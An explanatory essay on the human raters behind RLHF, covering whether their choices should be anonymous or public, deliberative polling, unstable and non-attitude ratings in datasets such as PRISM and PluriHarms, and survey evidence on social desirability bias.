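Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is probably too strong. The principles came from a separate project, not from the raters' instructions. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some answers, and a rater could have noticed a problem that none of the 21 principles covered. A written reason would help distinguish a justified exception from a careless click, which is why the researchers want datasets to document such decisions.

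An auditor could do all of this without knowing anyone's name. A lasting alias for each rater would show which ratings came from the same person. That would be enough to find out whether a few people made most of the odd choices, and it would also help a developer remove a saboteur's ratings.

### What each kind of rater owes, and to whom

Who should check a rater depends on the rater's role. In one of the three roles Coyne distinguishes, raters extend the designers' judgment. They try to answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them whenever they disagree. Coyne places OpenAI's work on InstructGPT in this role.

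Raters who supply evidence tell the designers something the designers don't already know, either a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or an attitude, such as whether a community finds an answer offensive. Coyne counts Anthropic's early work as an example because the company mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

Raters with authority can settle a question even if the designers think the answer is wrong, because their authority comes from who they are rather than what they know. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have this authority, but thinks a group might have it as a "mini-legislature". Its members would have to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer would probably have to agree to be bound by their decisions.

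Coyne does not work out who should be able to see each rater's choices. The example questions in the table are Coyne's, but the last two columns are inferred from the roles.

| Role | Example question | Who should check the raters | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The developer | Each rater's choices, to compare with its own |
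| Evidence about facts | Is its advice about a drug dose correct? | Someone who can test accuracy | Qualifications and a record of past answers under an alias |
| Evidence about attitudes | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | An auditor of the sample | How the developer found the raters, but not who gave which answer |
| Authority | Should it say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | The public | The selection method, the result and the reasons, and perhaps names |

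The case for making raters answer publicly is therefore strongest when they have authority. Answering to a named audience would add little to a test of factual accuracy, and could spoil a survey of attitudes by making people less candid.

Raters with authority also need protection from the developer. Coyne considers the objection that people who answer to a company can't have authority over it, and replies that governments sometimes create agencies and let them operate independently. Raters would not have that independence if the developer could drop them for voting the wrong way. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent", because choosing raters for their agreement with the designers removes the independence that authority requires.

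Developers may have an incentive to say that they deferred to experts or to representatives of the public, while keeping control through instructions, screening and the power to overrule. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting the existing term "agency laundering". Raters would appear partly responsible for a harmful answer, although the developer had kept most of the power.

Publishing raters' names could make this worse. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about an eating disorder, and journalists find the names of 40 people who rated similar answers. The company wrote the instructions, chose the raters, decided which ratings to keep and released the model, but the 40 people might be easier to blame. To hold the right people responsible, the public would need to see the company's decisions as well as the raters'. Coyne notes that the extension model has the advantage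 of leaving responsibility clearly with the developer.

### Voters, legislators and jurors

Democracies apply different secrecy rules to different public decision-makers. Citizens vote secretly, legislators usually vote openly, and jurors deliberate in private and announce their verdict in open court. In *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, Ferejohn distinguishes choosing representatives from deliberating about policy, and points out that either can happen in secret or in the open. Experts may sometimes need closed sessions to design an effective policy, but those sessions can harm people who aren't present.

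A user who picks the better of two answers is most like a voter. The user speaks for themselves and usually has a tiny share of the total influence, so secrecy seems reasonable. People who write a constitution for a model are more like legislators, because they make general rules that others will have to live under.

Paid raters are harder to classify because their power over people who have no vote resembles a legislator's, while their daily work is closer to a juror's. They apply a broad standard, such as harmfulness, to one case after another, often with no personal stake in the result. Coyne also cites the philosopher David Estlund's view that people have reason to accept jury verdicts because juries tend to find the truth and their members are chosen at random. A rater pool could aim to be both accurate and randomly selected.

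Current rater pools fall well short of a jury. Jurors hear arguments from both sides and discuss a single case together, while a rater may judge thousands of answers alone. A jury would also lose its independence if the court dismissed everyone who disagreed with the judge, and OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters partly for agreement with its researchers.

The jury does suggest a workable compromise on how much to reveal about raters. A developer could publish the question, the make-up of the group, the result and the main reasons on each side, without revealing how any individual voted. For example, it might report that 31 of 50 randomly chosen people wanted a model to answer questions about a disputed election, and explain why the other 19 objected. Users could then challenge the reasons without targeting individual raters. *Voting Secrecy and the Right to Justification* (2018) considers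 similar compromises for elections, where citizens are expected to justify their positions to each other but vote in secret.

This would give up some of the pressure that Mill, Brennan and Pettit wanted, because no juror has to defend a personal vote to the public. But jurors do have to face one another, and they may challenge a weak argument immediately.

Raters' working conditions are another reason not to treat them as legislators. Legislators choose public life and usually have a salary, staff and some protection. A rater on a temporary contract who marked an answer about abortion or Gaza as acceptable might receive threats at home with no one to help. Nobody knows how often this would happen, because developers don't name their raters. Even a few cases could lead the most vulnerable people to quit, leaving the confident ones whom Lever expected open voting to favour.

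Low pay makes careful explanations expensive for the rater. Suppose a rater earns 50 cents per comparison and completes one every two minutes, which comes to $15 an hour. If the company requires a five-minute explanation for each choice without raising the rate, the rater's pay falls to about $4.30 an hour. The rater would have good reason to write something short and uncontroversial, or to copy an earlier explanation.

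Brennan and Pettit expected open voting to work because people would prepare to defend their votes. Confidentiality rules, like the one Anthropic gave some crowdworkers in 2022, would prevent even named raters from defending their ratings.

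## The case for judgments made after discussion

Hiding raters' names can protect honest opinions and publishing them can discourage selfish ones, but neither helps much when a rater has no opinion. Suppose a widow asks a chatbot to write to her in the voice of her dead husband, and a rater has to choose between an answer that plays along and one that gently declines. The rater may never have thought about this, may not know how such conversations affect grieving people, and may never have met anyone who found one comforting or horrifying. The argument for discussion, which comes mostly from research on opinion polls, is that people in this position should hear the facts and the other side before they judge.

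### Answers without opinions

The American political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), analysed interviews that asked the same people the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side two years later, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. He estimated from voting records that about 90% of members of Congress would have done so.

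People's 1960 answers were also as predictable from their 1956 answers as from their 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less often than answers two years apart. Converse concluded that some people had fixed opinions and the rest gave more or less random answers, which he called non-attitudes. This model fitted one question almost perfectly, which was whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. It fitted the other questions a little less well, probably because a few people really had changed their minds.

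The model gives a rough estimate of how many people had an opinion. If a share s never change sides and everyone else tosses a coin each time, the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, or about 30 percent of the public. Even someone who answers consistently may have no opinion, because a coin-tosser has a one in four chance of taking the same side in all three interviews.

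Critics replied that people might have real opinions that blunt survey questions missed. Converse had checked this by looking at people who raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard question on that subject were much steadier, so the question worked for people who cared about the subject. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell also side with Converse, but they think that opinions based on a little thought and information are more common than no opinion at all.

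Converse found that different people cared about different issues. A rater might have firm views on medical privacy and none on imitating the dead, so hiring only thoughtful people wouldn't solve the problem.

Random answers do limited damage to a reward model. Suppose half of raters have an opinion and 90 percent of them prefer answer A, while the other half choose at random. A wins 70 percent of comparisons, and the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from about 2.2 to 0.85, but A still scores higher. Raters without an opinion do more damage if they choose based on something irrelevant. If those with an opinion split 60 to 40 for A, and 80 percent of the others pick B because it is longer, A wins only 40 percent of comparisons. The reward model then scores B higher, even though most people with an opinion preferred A.

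### Unstable ratings of AI answers

Raters of AI answers also change their minds. In an experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent for strong preferences and 59 percent for slight ones. The questions weren't chosen for their moral difficulty, so a lack of considered values can't fully explain the changes.

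In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes in two public datasets. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A constructed preference responds to something real, but may change with the day or the wording. For instance, people choose differently when told that 90 percent of patients survive a treatment than when told that 10 percent die.

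One of the datasets was PRISM, whose participants scored AI answers from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges and found 136 that the same participant had scored at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. One participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help.

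The researchers then judged what lay behind each of the 44 pairs. They classed 25 of them, or 57 percent, as non-attitudes.

| What the exchange was about | Pairs | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Confusion about the task | Real but unsettled preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taste or personal judgment | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
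| Contested values | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing or other set tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

These results provide very little evidence about whether people have opinions on moral questions. None of the 25 non-attitudes concerned contested values. The label also depended heavily on the subject, because the researchers looked for non-attitudes where they thought nobody could plausibly have a stable preference. They acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently. They examined only pairs with clashing scores, so the 57 percent isn't an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The 44 pairs also aren't fully independent, since three scores for one greeting make three pairs.

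The participant who scored "Hello" so differently may have had a reason. Kirk and colleagues showed PRISM participants up to four answers at once and had them rate each one on a slider that hid the number. The same greeting might deserve 100 beside three worse ones and 50 beside a warmer one. They also warn that the slider adds some noise to each person's scores.

Only four pairs are about values, but they are more relevant. One participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the participant had in mind at the time.

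The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they thought made equivalent requests in different words. In 17 percent of 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference, but a gap of 100 points is hard to justify.

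### Who counts as an inconsistent rater

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they had AI models group the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy. They compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much random sets of that rater's scores varied, then split the raters at the median. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

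Careful judgment can look like inconsistency under this measure. Suppose Anna and Ben each score a mild and a severe request about weapons, and a mild and a severe request about tax. Anna gives 90 to both weapons requests and 10 to both tax requests. Ben gives 10 to the mild requests and 90 to the severe ones. Anna's scores don't vary within a theme, so she counts as perfectly consistent. Ben's vary at least as much within a theme as in random sets, so he counts as having weak preferences or none, even though he paid attention to what each request asked for. This error is likely with PluriHarms because Li and colleagues deliberately generated prompts ranging from mild to severe.

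The 18.6 percent figure is also unclear. In the simulation behind it, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from all of them, reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 percent. Drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 prompts. The total of 28, or 18.7 percent, may explain the published number, but only 17 of those reversals came from removing inconsistent raters. Verdicts also reverse more easily here than in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues aimed to place 64 percent of the prompts at the three middle levels of an 11-level scale of harm.

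Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would improve a reward model. They also don't test discussion as a remedy, though they suggest that deliberation may make unsettled preferences firmer. They mainly recommend repeating some items, varying the wording and letting raters say they are unsure. They show that raters can contradict themselves, but Converse's surveys are still much better evidence that people lack opinions on public questions.

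### What people would think under good conditions

James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, thinks consultation should directly address people's tendency to give opinions on issues they haven't studied. In *Nation in a Room*, he recalls surveys in which Americans gave opinions on the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which never existed. He attributes this to people's circumstances rather than stupidity. They have little reason to study an issue that their one opinion won't decide, and they mostly discuss politics with people like themselves.

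A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample before and after briefing and discussion. In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, Fishkin says the poll should show what the public would think "under good conditions". For that, people need accurate evidence for and against each option, time to discuss it in depth, and answers to their questions.

Fishkin doesn't expect participants to become experts. Experts might estimate how often imitating a dead husband deepens a widow's grief, but they have no special authority to decide whether the comfort is worth the pretence. If they don't consult the public, they will probably use their own values. An ordinary poll about values doesn't help much. Fishkin thinks general values soon turn into slogans when people don't have to apply them. Almost everyone would agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind, but to answer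 the widow's request, they have to decide how much honesty to give up for kindness.

He compares AI developers to elected representatives, who can follow their constituents' wishes, use their own judgment, or do what their constituents would want if well informed. A developer can similarly train a model on raters' immediate choices, impose its own judgment, or try to find out what people would choose after learning more. Someone who needs an answer about medicine would probably prefer the developer to act on informed opinions.

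Luskin and colleagues reject the objection that individual mistakes cancel out and a large group therefore gives much the same answer whether or not its members are well informed. Averaging can't correct a mistake that most people share. In a 2003 deliberative poll in the United States, for example, only 19 percent of participants knew at first that foreign aid was 1 percent of the budget or less. Most participants initially wanted to cut foreign aid, but after learning more, most wanted to increase it.

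Leaving out everyone who has no opinion would be cheaper. Converse thought researchers should set such people aside on the issue in question, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight. This makes sense for a greeting. On the widow's request, however, it could exclude people who may have to live with the answer and leave the decision to recently bereaved people, campaigners and companies that sell such chatbots. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* likewise warns that highly motivated people may be very unrepresentative.

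Fishkin also rejects the jury as a model for deciding questions of value. He considers juries too small and unrepresentative, and worries that members will give in to pressure for a unanimous verdict. A panel of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so even if 31 members wanted a model to answer questions about a disputed election, the public might be evenly split. National deliberative polls usually have 300 to 500 participants, who record their final judgments in confidential questionnaires that Fishkin compares to secret ballots. Discussion is therefore compatible with much of the case for anonymity.

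### Finding opinions or forming them

Fishkin's argument doesn't depend on the claim that discussion reveals values people had all along. Writing about his deliberative polls on energy in Texas, he accepted that many of the final opinions had undoubtedly replaced non-attitudes, in which case those participants had no earlier opinion to reveal.

Discussion may still uncover values that some people already hold. A rater might deeply dislike deception but not see how that applies to the widow's request until another participant points it out. The political scientist John Zaller had argued that survey answers depend heavily on which considerations come to mind, but he later conceded that he had understated the force of opinions that people may be unable to put into words for a survey.

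A developer should be careful about which of these it claims. If discussion forms new opinions, the developer can claim only that a sample of people reached certain conclusions after a particular briefing and discussion, not that it has discovered what the public values. Supporters of discussion then have to explain why those conclusions deserve more weight than the ones people would have reached alone in a minute.

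### Why one new opinion might be better than another

The clearest reason to prefer judgments made after discussion is that participants are better informed. An opinion that depends on a false belief about the foreign aid budget is worse than one that doesn't, even by the standards of the person who holds it. But facts don't determine how much honesty should matter, and somebody has to choose which facts participants hear. Before a deliberative poll on whether Australia should become a republic, an advisory committee that included both campaigns went through 19 drafts of the briefing. A developer that wrote its own briefing on how chatbots should treat lonely customers would have a financial interest in the result.

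Stability is easier to measure, but it is a less convincing reason to prefer judgments made after discussion. If someone's answer changes every week, a developer can't know which version to train on. But prejudices and bad habits can also be stable. A rater who always picks the longer answer would pass any test of consistency, while one who changes their mind after hearing a good argument would fail, even though discussion is meant to produce such changes.

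The best reason to prefer judgments made after discussion is probably that people would endorse their new opinions on reflection, knowing how they came to hold them. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) defend deliberative polls partly on this ground in *DeliberationBench*, arguing that participants who change their minds do so mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse, rather than because outside forces steer them. A rater could accept having changed their mind after a bereaved person described what such a conversation was like, but would probably be embarrassed to learn that their opinion had depended on the order of the answers.

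However, endorsement is hard to verify. People can sincerely accept a conclusion without knowing what led them to it, and in experiments on choice blindness, some defend choices they never made. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can select briefing material from a completely neutral position. Participants who never heard an important objection might endorse a conclusion they would otherwise have rejected.

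A developer could therefore repeat the process with different briefing authors and moderators. If separate samples reached similar conclusions, those conclusions would be less likely to depend on how one team presented the issue. In a related comparison, Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to AI chatbots, most of them about policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls and the rest about travel. Across 65 proposals, average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. People's views had also moved closer together in the polls, but this did not happen in the chatbot conversations. The way people discussed an issue therefore seems to have affected how much they still disagreed afterwards.

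## Do people give different answers when they can be identified?

The arguments for anonymous and for public rating both depend on people answering differently when others know who they are. Kuran expected people to hide their views in front of an audience, while Mill expected them to find views they could defend. Survey researchers have studied social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, since at least the 1950s, because a survey about drugs, sex or voting is of little use if people lie.

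In *Sensitive questions in surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan (2007) reviewed this research and concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is quite common and depends largely on the situation. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassing themselves in front of an interviewer or getting into trouble with someone else who might find out. How much they edit depends on the survey's design and on whether they have anything embarrassing to report.

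Yan (2016), in *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, separates questions that are sensitive to ask from questions that are sensitive to answer. Almost anyone may resent a question about income, but a question about marijuana is awkward mainly for people who use it. Most of the questions raters answer about values are of the second kind. For example, whether a chatbot should help someone find an abortion clinic is hard to answer mainly for raters who disagree with their friends and employer.

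### Telling a person or telling a screen

The simplest way to measure the bias is to have some people answer an interviewer and others answer the same questions alone. Tourangeau and Smith (1996), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, did this with more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois. One group answered an interviewer who used a computer, a second read the questions on a screen and entered their own answers, and a third did the same but also heard a recording of the questions. People who entered their own answers were more likely to admit using illegal drugs, especially if they heard the recording.

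Yan collected results from several studies of this kind. Each ratio below is the private estimate divided by the estimate from interviews, so 1.81 means that if 10 percent of people told an interviewer they had used cocaine, about 18 percent reported it on a computer.

| What people reported | Private method | Interviewer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking at least 100 cigarettes, ever | Text message | Telephone | 1.08 |
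| A criminal conviction | Mail | Face to face | 1.16 |
| Marijuana use, ever | Automated phone call | Telephone | 1.26 |
| Marijuana use, ever | Computer with recording | Face to face | 1.48 |
| Same-gender sexual experience | Automated phone call | Telephone | 1.56 |
| Cocaine use, ever | Computer with recording | Face to face | 1.81 |
| Number of sexual partners | Computer with recording | Face to face | 1.93 |

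Reported numbers of sexual partners provide a partial check on whether higher answers are more accurate. In a closed population with as many men as women, both sexes must have the same average number of opposite-sex partners, because every new pairing adds one partner to each sex's total. In surveys, men consistently report more partners than women do. Tourangeau and Smith found that answering alone tended to narrow this gap, which suggests that people answered more accurately and didn't just report more of everything.

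The research organisation had selected these people for its sample, so none of them were anonymous to it. Answering alone meant only that no interviewer was present and, in some cases, that no spouse was within earshot. Most raters already have this much privacy from bystanders, but not from their employer.

Even people who answer a questionnaire alone pick up hints from it about what is normal. Tourangeau and Smith also varied the answer options for the number of sexual partners in the past five years. According to Yan, the average was 2.6 when the options ran from 0 to "5 and more", 3.1 when people could write any number, and 5.3 when the options went up to "100 and more". Changing the options therefore made about as much difference as the largest gap between private and interviewer-led answers in the table.

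### Checking answers against records

Official records give a firmer test where they exist. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) gathers studies that compared each person's answer with independent evidence of what that person had done. People who have done something shameful often deny it, while hardly anyone confesses to a shameful act they didn't commit. With admirable behaviour such as voting, people often claim to have done it when they haven't, but rarely deny it when they have. If people had simply forgotten or misunderstood, they should make mistakes in both directions.

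The size of the error varies widely. In a study of Ugandan businesses, 85 percent of the firms that had evaded tax said they hadn't. Self-reports of social security fraud and of cheating in experiments can also be less than half the true figure. Errors about education are fairly small. When researchers checked five decades of Norwegian election surveys against official registers, 96 percent of answers about voting were correct. In a separate experiment in Norway, 4.2 percent of people interviewed by phone falsely said they had voted, compared with 2.8 percent of those who answered online without an interviewer.

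Researchers can't check people's stated opinions against records, because no register lists what people really think about immigration or euthanasia. Instead, they have tried to design questions whose answers even the interviewer can't trace to a person.

### A list experiment with real numbers

In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list apply to them, but not which ones. A random half of them see one extra statement, the sensitive one. Because the split is random, any difference between the two groups' average counts should come from that statement.

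*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) describes a survey that the political scientist Eric Kramon conducted after Kenya's 2007 elections. The control group heard four statements about the campaign, such as having seen posters in the area or having met a politician. Another group heard the same four, plus a statement that they had voted for a party or politician because of a gift of money. People answered with the number of statements that applied to them.

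| Number of statements that applied | Control group | Group with the extra statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 people | 215 people |
| 2 | 235 | 204 |
| 3 | 72 | 113 |
| 4 | 25 | 29 |
| 5 | Not possible | 8 |
| Total people | 622 | 569 |
| Total statements | 1,076 | 1,118 |
| Average per person | 1.73 | 1.96 |

The averages differ by about 0.235 before rounding, so an estimated 23 or 24 percent of voters had sold their vote. Clearly fewer people admitted this when interviewers asked directly. A third group heard a milder statement, that they had received money from a party or politician. Its average of 1.93 implies that about 20 percent had, which is close to the share who said so when asked directly. Kenyans in this survey were apparently willing to say that they had taken money, but not that it had influenced their vote.

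The two estimates can't both be exactly right, however. Nobody can vote for a party because of its money without having received some, so the share who received money should be at least as large as the share who sold their votes. The discrepancy is probably due to chance, since with groups of this size the estimate for vote selling has a 95 percent margin of error of about 10 points either way.

List experiments are always this imprecise, because only some people see the sensitive statement and the other statements add noise to the answers. Blair and colleagues calculate that a direct question put to 2,000 people typically has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for a list experiment. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision, so it is worth using only if the direct question is badly biased. According to a later list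 of corrections, *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, the bias has to exceed 5.6 points in a survey of 1,000 people before a list experiment will usually come closer to the truth.

The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change how they treat the others. It doesn't protect anyone to whom every statement applies. The eight Kenyans who answered "five" were in effect telling the interviewer that they had sold their votes.

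### Hiding an answer behind a coin

Randomised response is a survey method that uses chance to hide each person's answer. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 100 raters have ever chosen an answer just to please an auditor. Each rater flips a coin in private, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and says "yes" if it lands tails. A "yes" reveals little about any one rater, but the company can still estimate the total. If p is the true share, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.5 + 0.5p. If 80 raters say "yes", the company can estimate that about 60 of them have tried to please an auditor.

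The calculation goes wrong when people ignore the coin toss. Raters who have done nothing wrong may not want to say "yes" just because the coin tells them to. If 60 of the 100 said "no", p would be a meaningless −0.2. Some studies have produced negative estimates because people gave the wrong answer to the harmless part of the task.

An earlier analysis cited by Bursztyn and colleagues found that randomised response raises admissions of stigmatised behaviour by about 11 percentage points on average. But when Bursztyn and colleagues compared the method's estimates with records of what people had done, many of the estimates were far off. In one set of experiments, more than 79 percent of participants said they fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23 percent trusted the method to make them completely anonymous. An elaborate procedure can also make people more guarded by alerting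 them that a question is dangerous.

List experiments have a similar problem. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that checked them against individual records, and in both the list was less accurate than a direct question. Among the Ugandan firms, false confessions made up about 18 percent of all reports of tax evasion in the list format, compared with 5 percent when interviewers asked directly. So a higher rate of admission can come from confusion as well as honesty. The results below measure the gap between two methods, which may not equal the amount of lying.

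### Which topics people misreport

Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment conducted through 2017 and found 264 on sensitive topics for which they could compare the list with a direct question. The table gives the direct estimate minus the list estimate in percentage points. A negative number means fewer people admitted something when asked directly, and a positive number means more people claimed it.

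| Topic | Expected error | Studies | Average gap | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian rulers | Exaggeration | 21 | +14 | +7 to +21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian rulers | Concealment | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Selling votes | Concealment | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Having voted | Exaggeration | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Racial prejudice | Concealment | 9 | +4 | −2 to +9 |
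| Religious prejudice | Concealment | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Concealment | 16 | −1 | −8 to +6 |

The gap is largest where people have most to fear, reaching 43 points in one study of support for an authoritarian regime. This fits Kuran's theory and matters for raters who live under such governments. If a survey company asked them directly whether a chatbot should criticise their president, they might mostly respond by praising the president.

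Across all topics, people concealed things by about 4 points on average and exaggerated by about 12. Answering questions about vote buying or authoritarian politics can risk punishment as well as shame, while most judgments about AI answers risk neither, so 14 points is probably too high a guess for an ordinary rater in a democracy.

The results on prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, who had expected people to hide it. They suggest that the list may not hide people's answers well enough on this subject, or that people hold the views they report. The results may also depend on the question. One of the surveys on race found a gap of about 10 points that suggested people hid their views on policy, but a gap of about the same size in the opposite direction on matters such as interracial dating. Bursztyn and colleagues, by contrast, include racial and xenophobic attitudes among the subjects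 with evidence of social desirability bias. Because list experiments are imprecise, the results on prejudice can rule out an average bias of 10 or 15 points, but not a smaller one.

An average near zero can also hide two biases that cancel out. Blair and colleagues note that people may hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. Suppose 50 conservative and 50 liberal raters compare a firm and a gentle answer about immigration. In private, 30 of the conservatives and 20 of the liberals choose the firm one. When their friends can see, 35 conservatives and 15 liberals choose it. The total is 50 out of 100 both times, so comparing averages would show no bias. But the gap between the two groups has doubled from 20 percentage points to 40, and a developer relying on the public answers would conclude that the groups were much further apart than they really were.

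Detecting such differences requires a very large sample. Blair and colleagues calculate that even with 2,000 participants, a list experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference is more than 20 points.

### When a rater has reason to pretend

Blair and colleagues set out four conditions for this kind of bias, all of which must hold:

1. The person has someone in mind who might judge the answer, even if it is only themselves.
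2. They believe that this someone could learn or guess the answer.
3. They believe that this someone prefers a particular answer.
4. They expect a cost for giving a different one, such as embarrassment, a fine or violence.

A contractor meets all four conditions if they know that the developer compares their choices with its own, have guessed what it prefers, and need the work. Keeping their name from the public would not change this, because their audience is their employer. Someone at home who clicks a thumbs-up button to rate a recipe may not meet even the first condition.

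Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish three kinds of harm that an answer might bring to the person giving it: material harm, a worse reputation, and a worse self-image. Anonymity can prevent the first two if people trust it, but it can't prevent the third. An anonymous rater may still avoid choosing a cruel joke because they don't want to be someone who finds it funny.

Evidence on promises of anonymity is limited. People seem more willing to admit drug use or tax evasion when researchers assure them that nobody can trace their answers, but stressing the promise heavily may make them wonder why they need it. Complete anonymity may also make people less careful. Experiments on accountability test this more directly.

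### From confessions to moral choices

Most of this evidence is about facts that people can misreport in a survey, such as whether they took money for a vote. Raters usually judge something outside themselves, such as whether a chatbot should tell a dying patient the odds of survival. Their answers don't reveal past misconduct, but can still make them look kind, harsh, prudish or naive.

Experiments on sharing money come closer to such judgments, because participants have to decide what is fair. In the dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research suggesting that removing social pressure from this game may reduce giving and encourage random or unusual choices. They also cite a study that hid participants' identities from the experimenter in this and two other games about money, and found no significant effect.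 Hiding a choice from a researcher may matter less than hiding it from friends. Across experiments that change who can see what people do, Bursztyn and colleagues report large gaps between private and public behaviour.

A cheaper way to look for the bias in opinions is to ask some people how many others would *say* they agree with a policy, and ask other people how many would *truly* agree. A large difference suggests that people suspect others of hiding their real opinions. Bursztyn and some of his co-authors used this method in earlier studies, found only small differences, and concluded that the bias mattered little in those settings. A developer could ask its raters the same two questions about a chatbot that refuses to discuss religion. However, the method depends on people knowing what others privately think, and according to Kuran's account of hidden dissent, people often don't know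 this.

### Acting for the model's future

Unlike most survey respondents, raters also know that their answers will train an AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested whether this knowledge alone changes how people behave. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers that seem unfair.

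Participants in the five experiments received offers from other people and from an AI. The researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. In all five experiments, those told this changed their behaviour to teach the AI to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from it later. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from the researchers' university.

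An earlier conference paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes two experiments with this design in detail. The two papers may report some of the same experiments, so together they may contain fewer than seven separate tests. In the first experiment in the conference paper, 213 people recruited through Prolific each played 24 rounds. In every round they received an offer of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half the time from an AI and half from another person. The researchers treated offers of $1 to $3 as unfair.

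Of the participants, 110 were randomly chosen to be told that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. In every round, they saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103, the control group, were told nothing about training. The training group rejected more unfair offers than the control group, but the two groups treated fair offers similarly. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no clear difference.

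These participants might have acted out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would offer them more money next time. The second experiment therefore added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would encounter. Of 335 participants, 127 trained an AI for themselves, 107 trained one for others and 101 were in the control group. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, with no significant difference between the two.

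The size of these effects can be roughly estimated from the test statistics. In the first experiment, the training and control groups' acceptance of unfair offers differed by about a third of a standard deviation, the typical spread between individuals. In the second, the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations for people training an AI for themselves and 0.7 for those training it for others. Changing what people believed their answers were for had a moderate effect on their behaviour.

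However, rejecting unfair offers cost participants very little. The researchers picked one of the 24 rounds at random and paid a bonus of 5 percent of what the participant had earned in it, so turning down a $3 offer could cost at most 15 cents. Someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents on average, compared with someone who accepted them all. The researchers acknowledge that people might accept unfair offers more readily with more money at stake. But a paid rater loses no money by choosing the answer they think would make the model better, unless the employer objects.

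The 2024 experiments also tested whether the change would last. Participants could play again, and this time the researchers told them that their choices would not train an AI. People who had trained one before kept rejecting unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. If this happens to raters, a developer can't find out what they would ordinarily choose just by telling them that today's answers don't count. But the participants may instead have come to care more about fairness after thinking about it, and both explanations predict the same choices.

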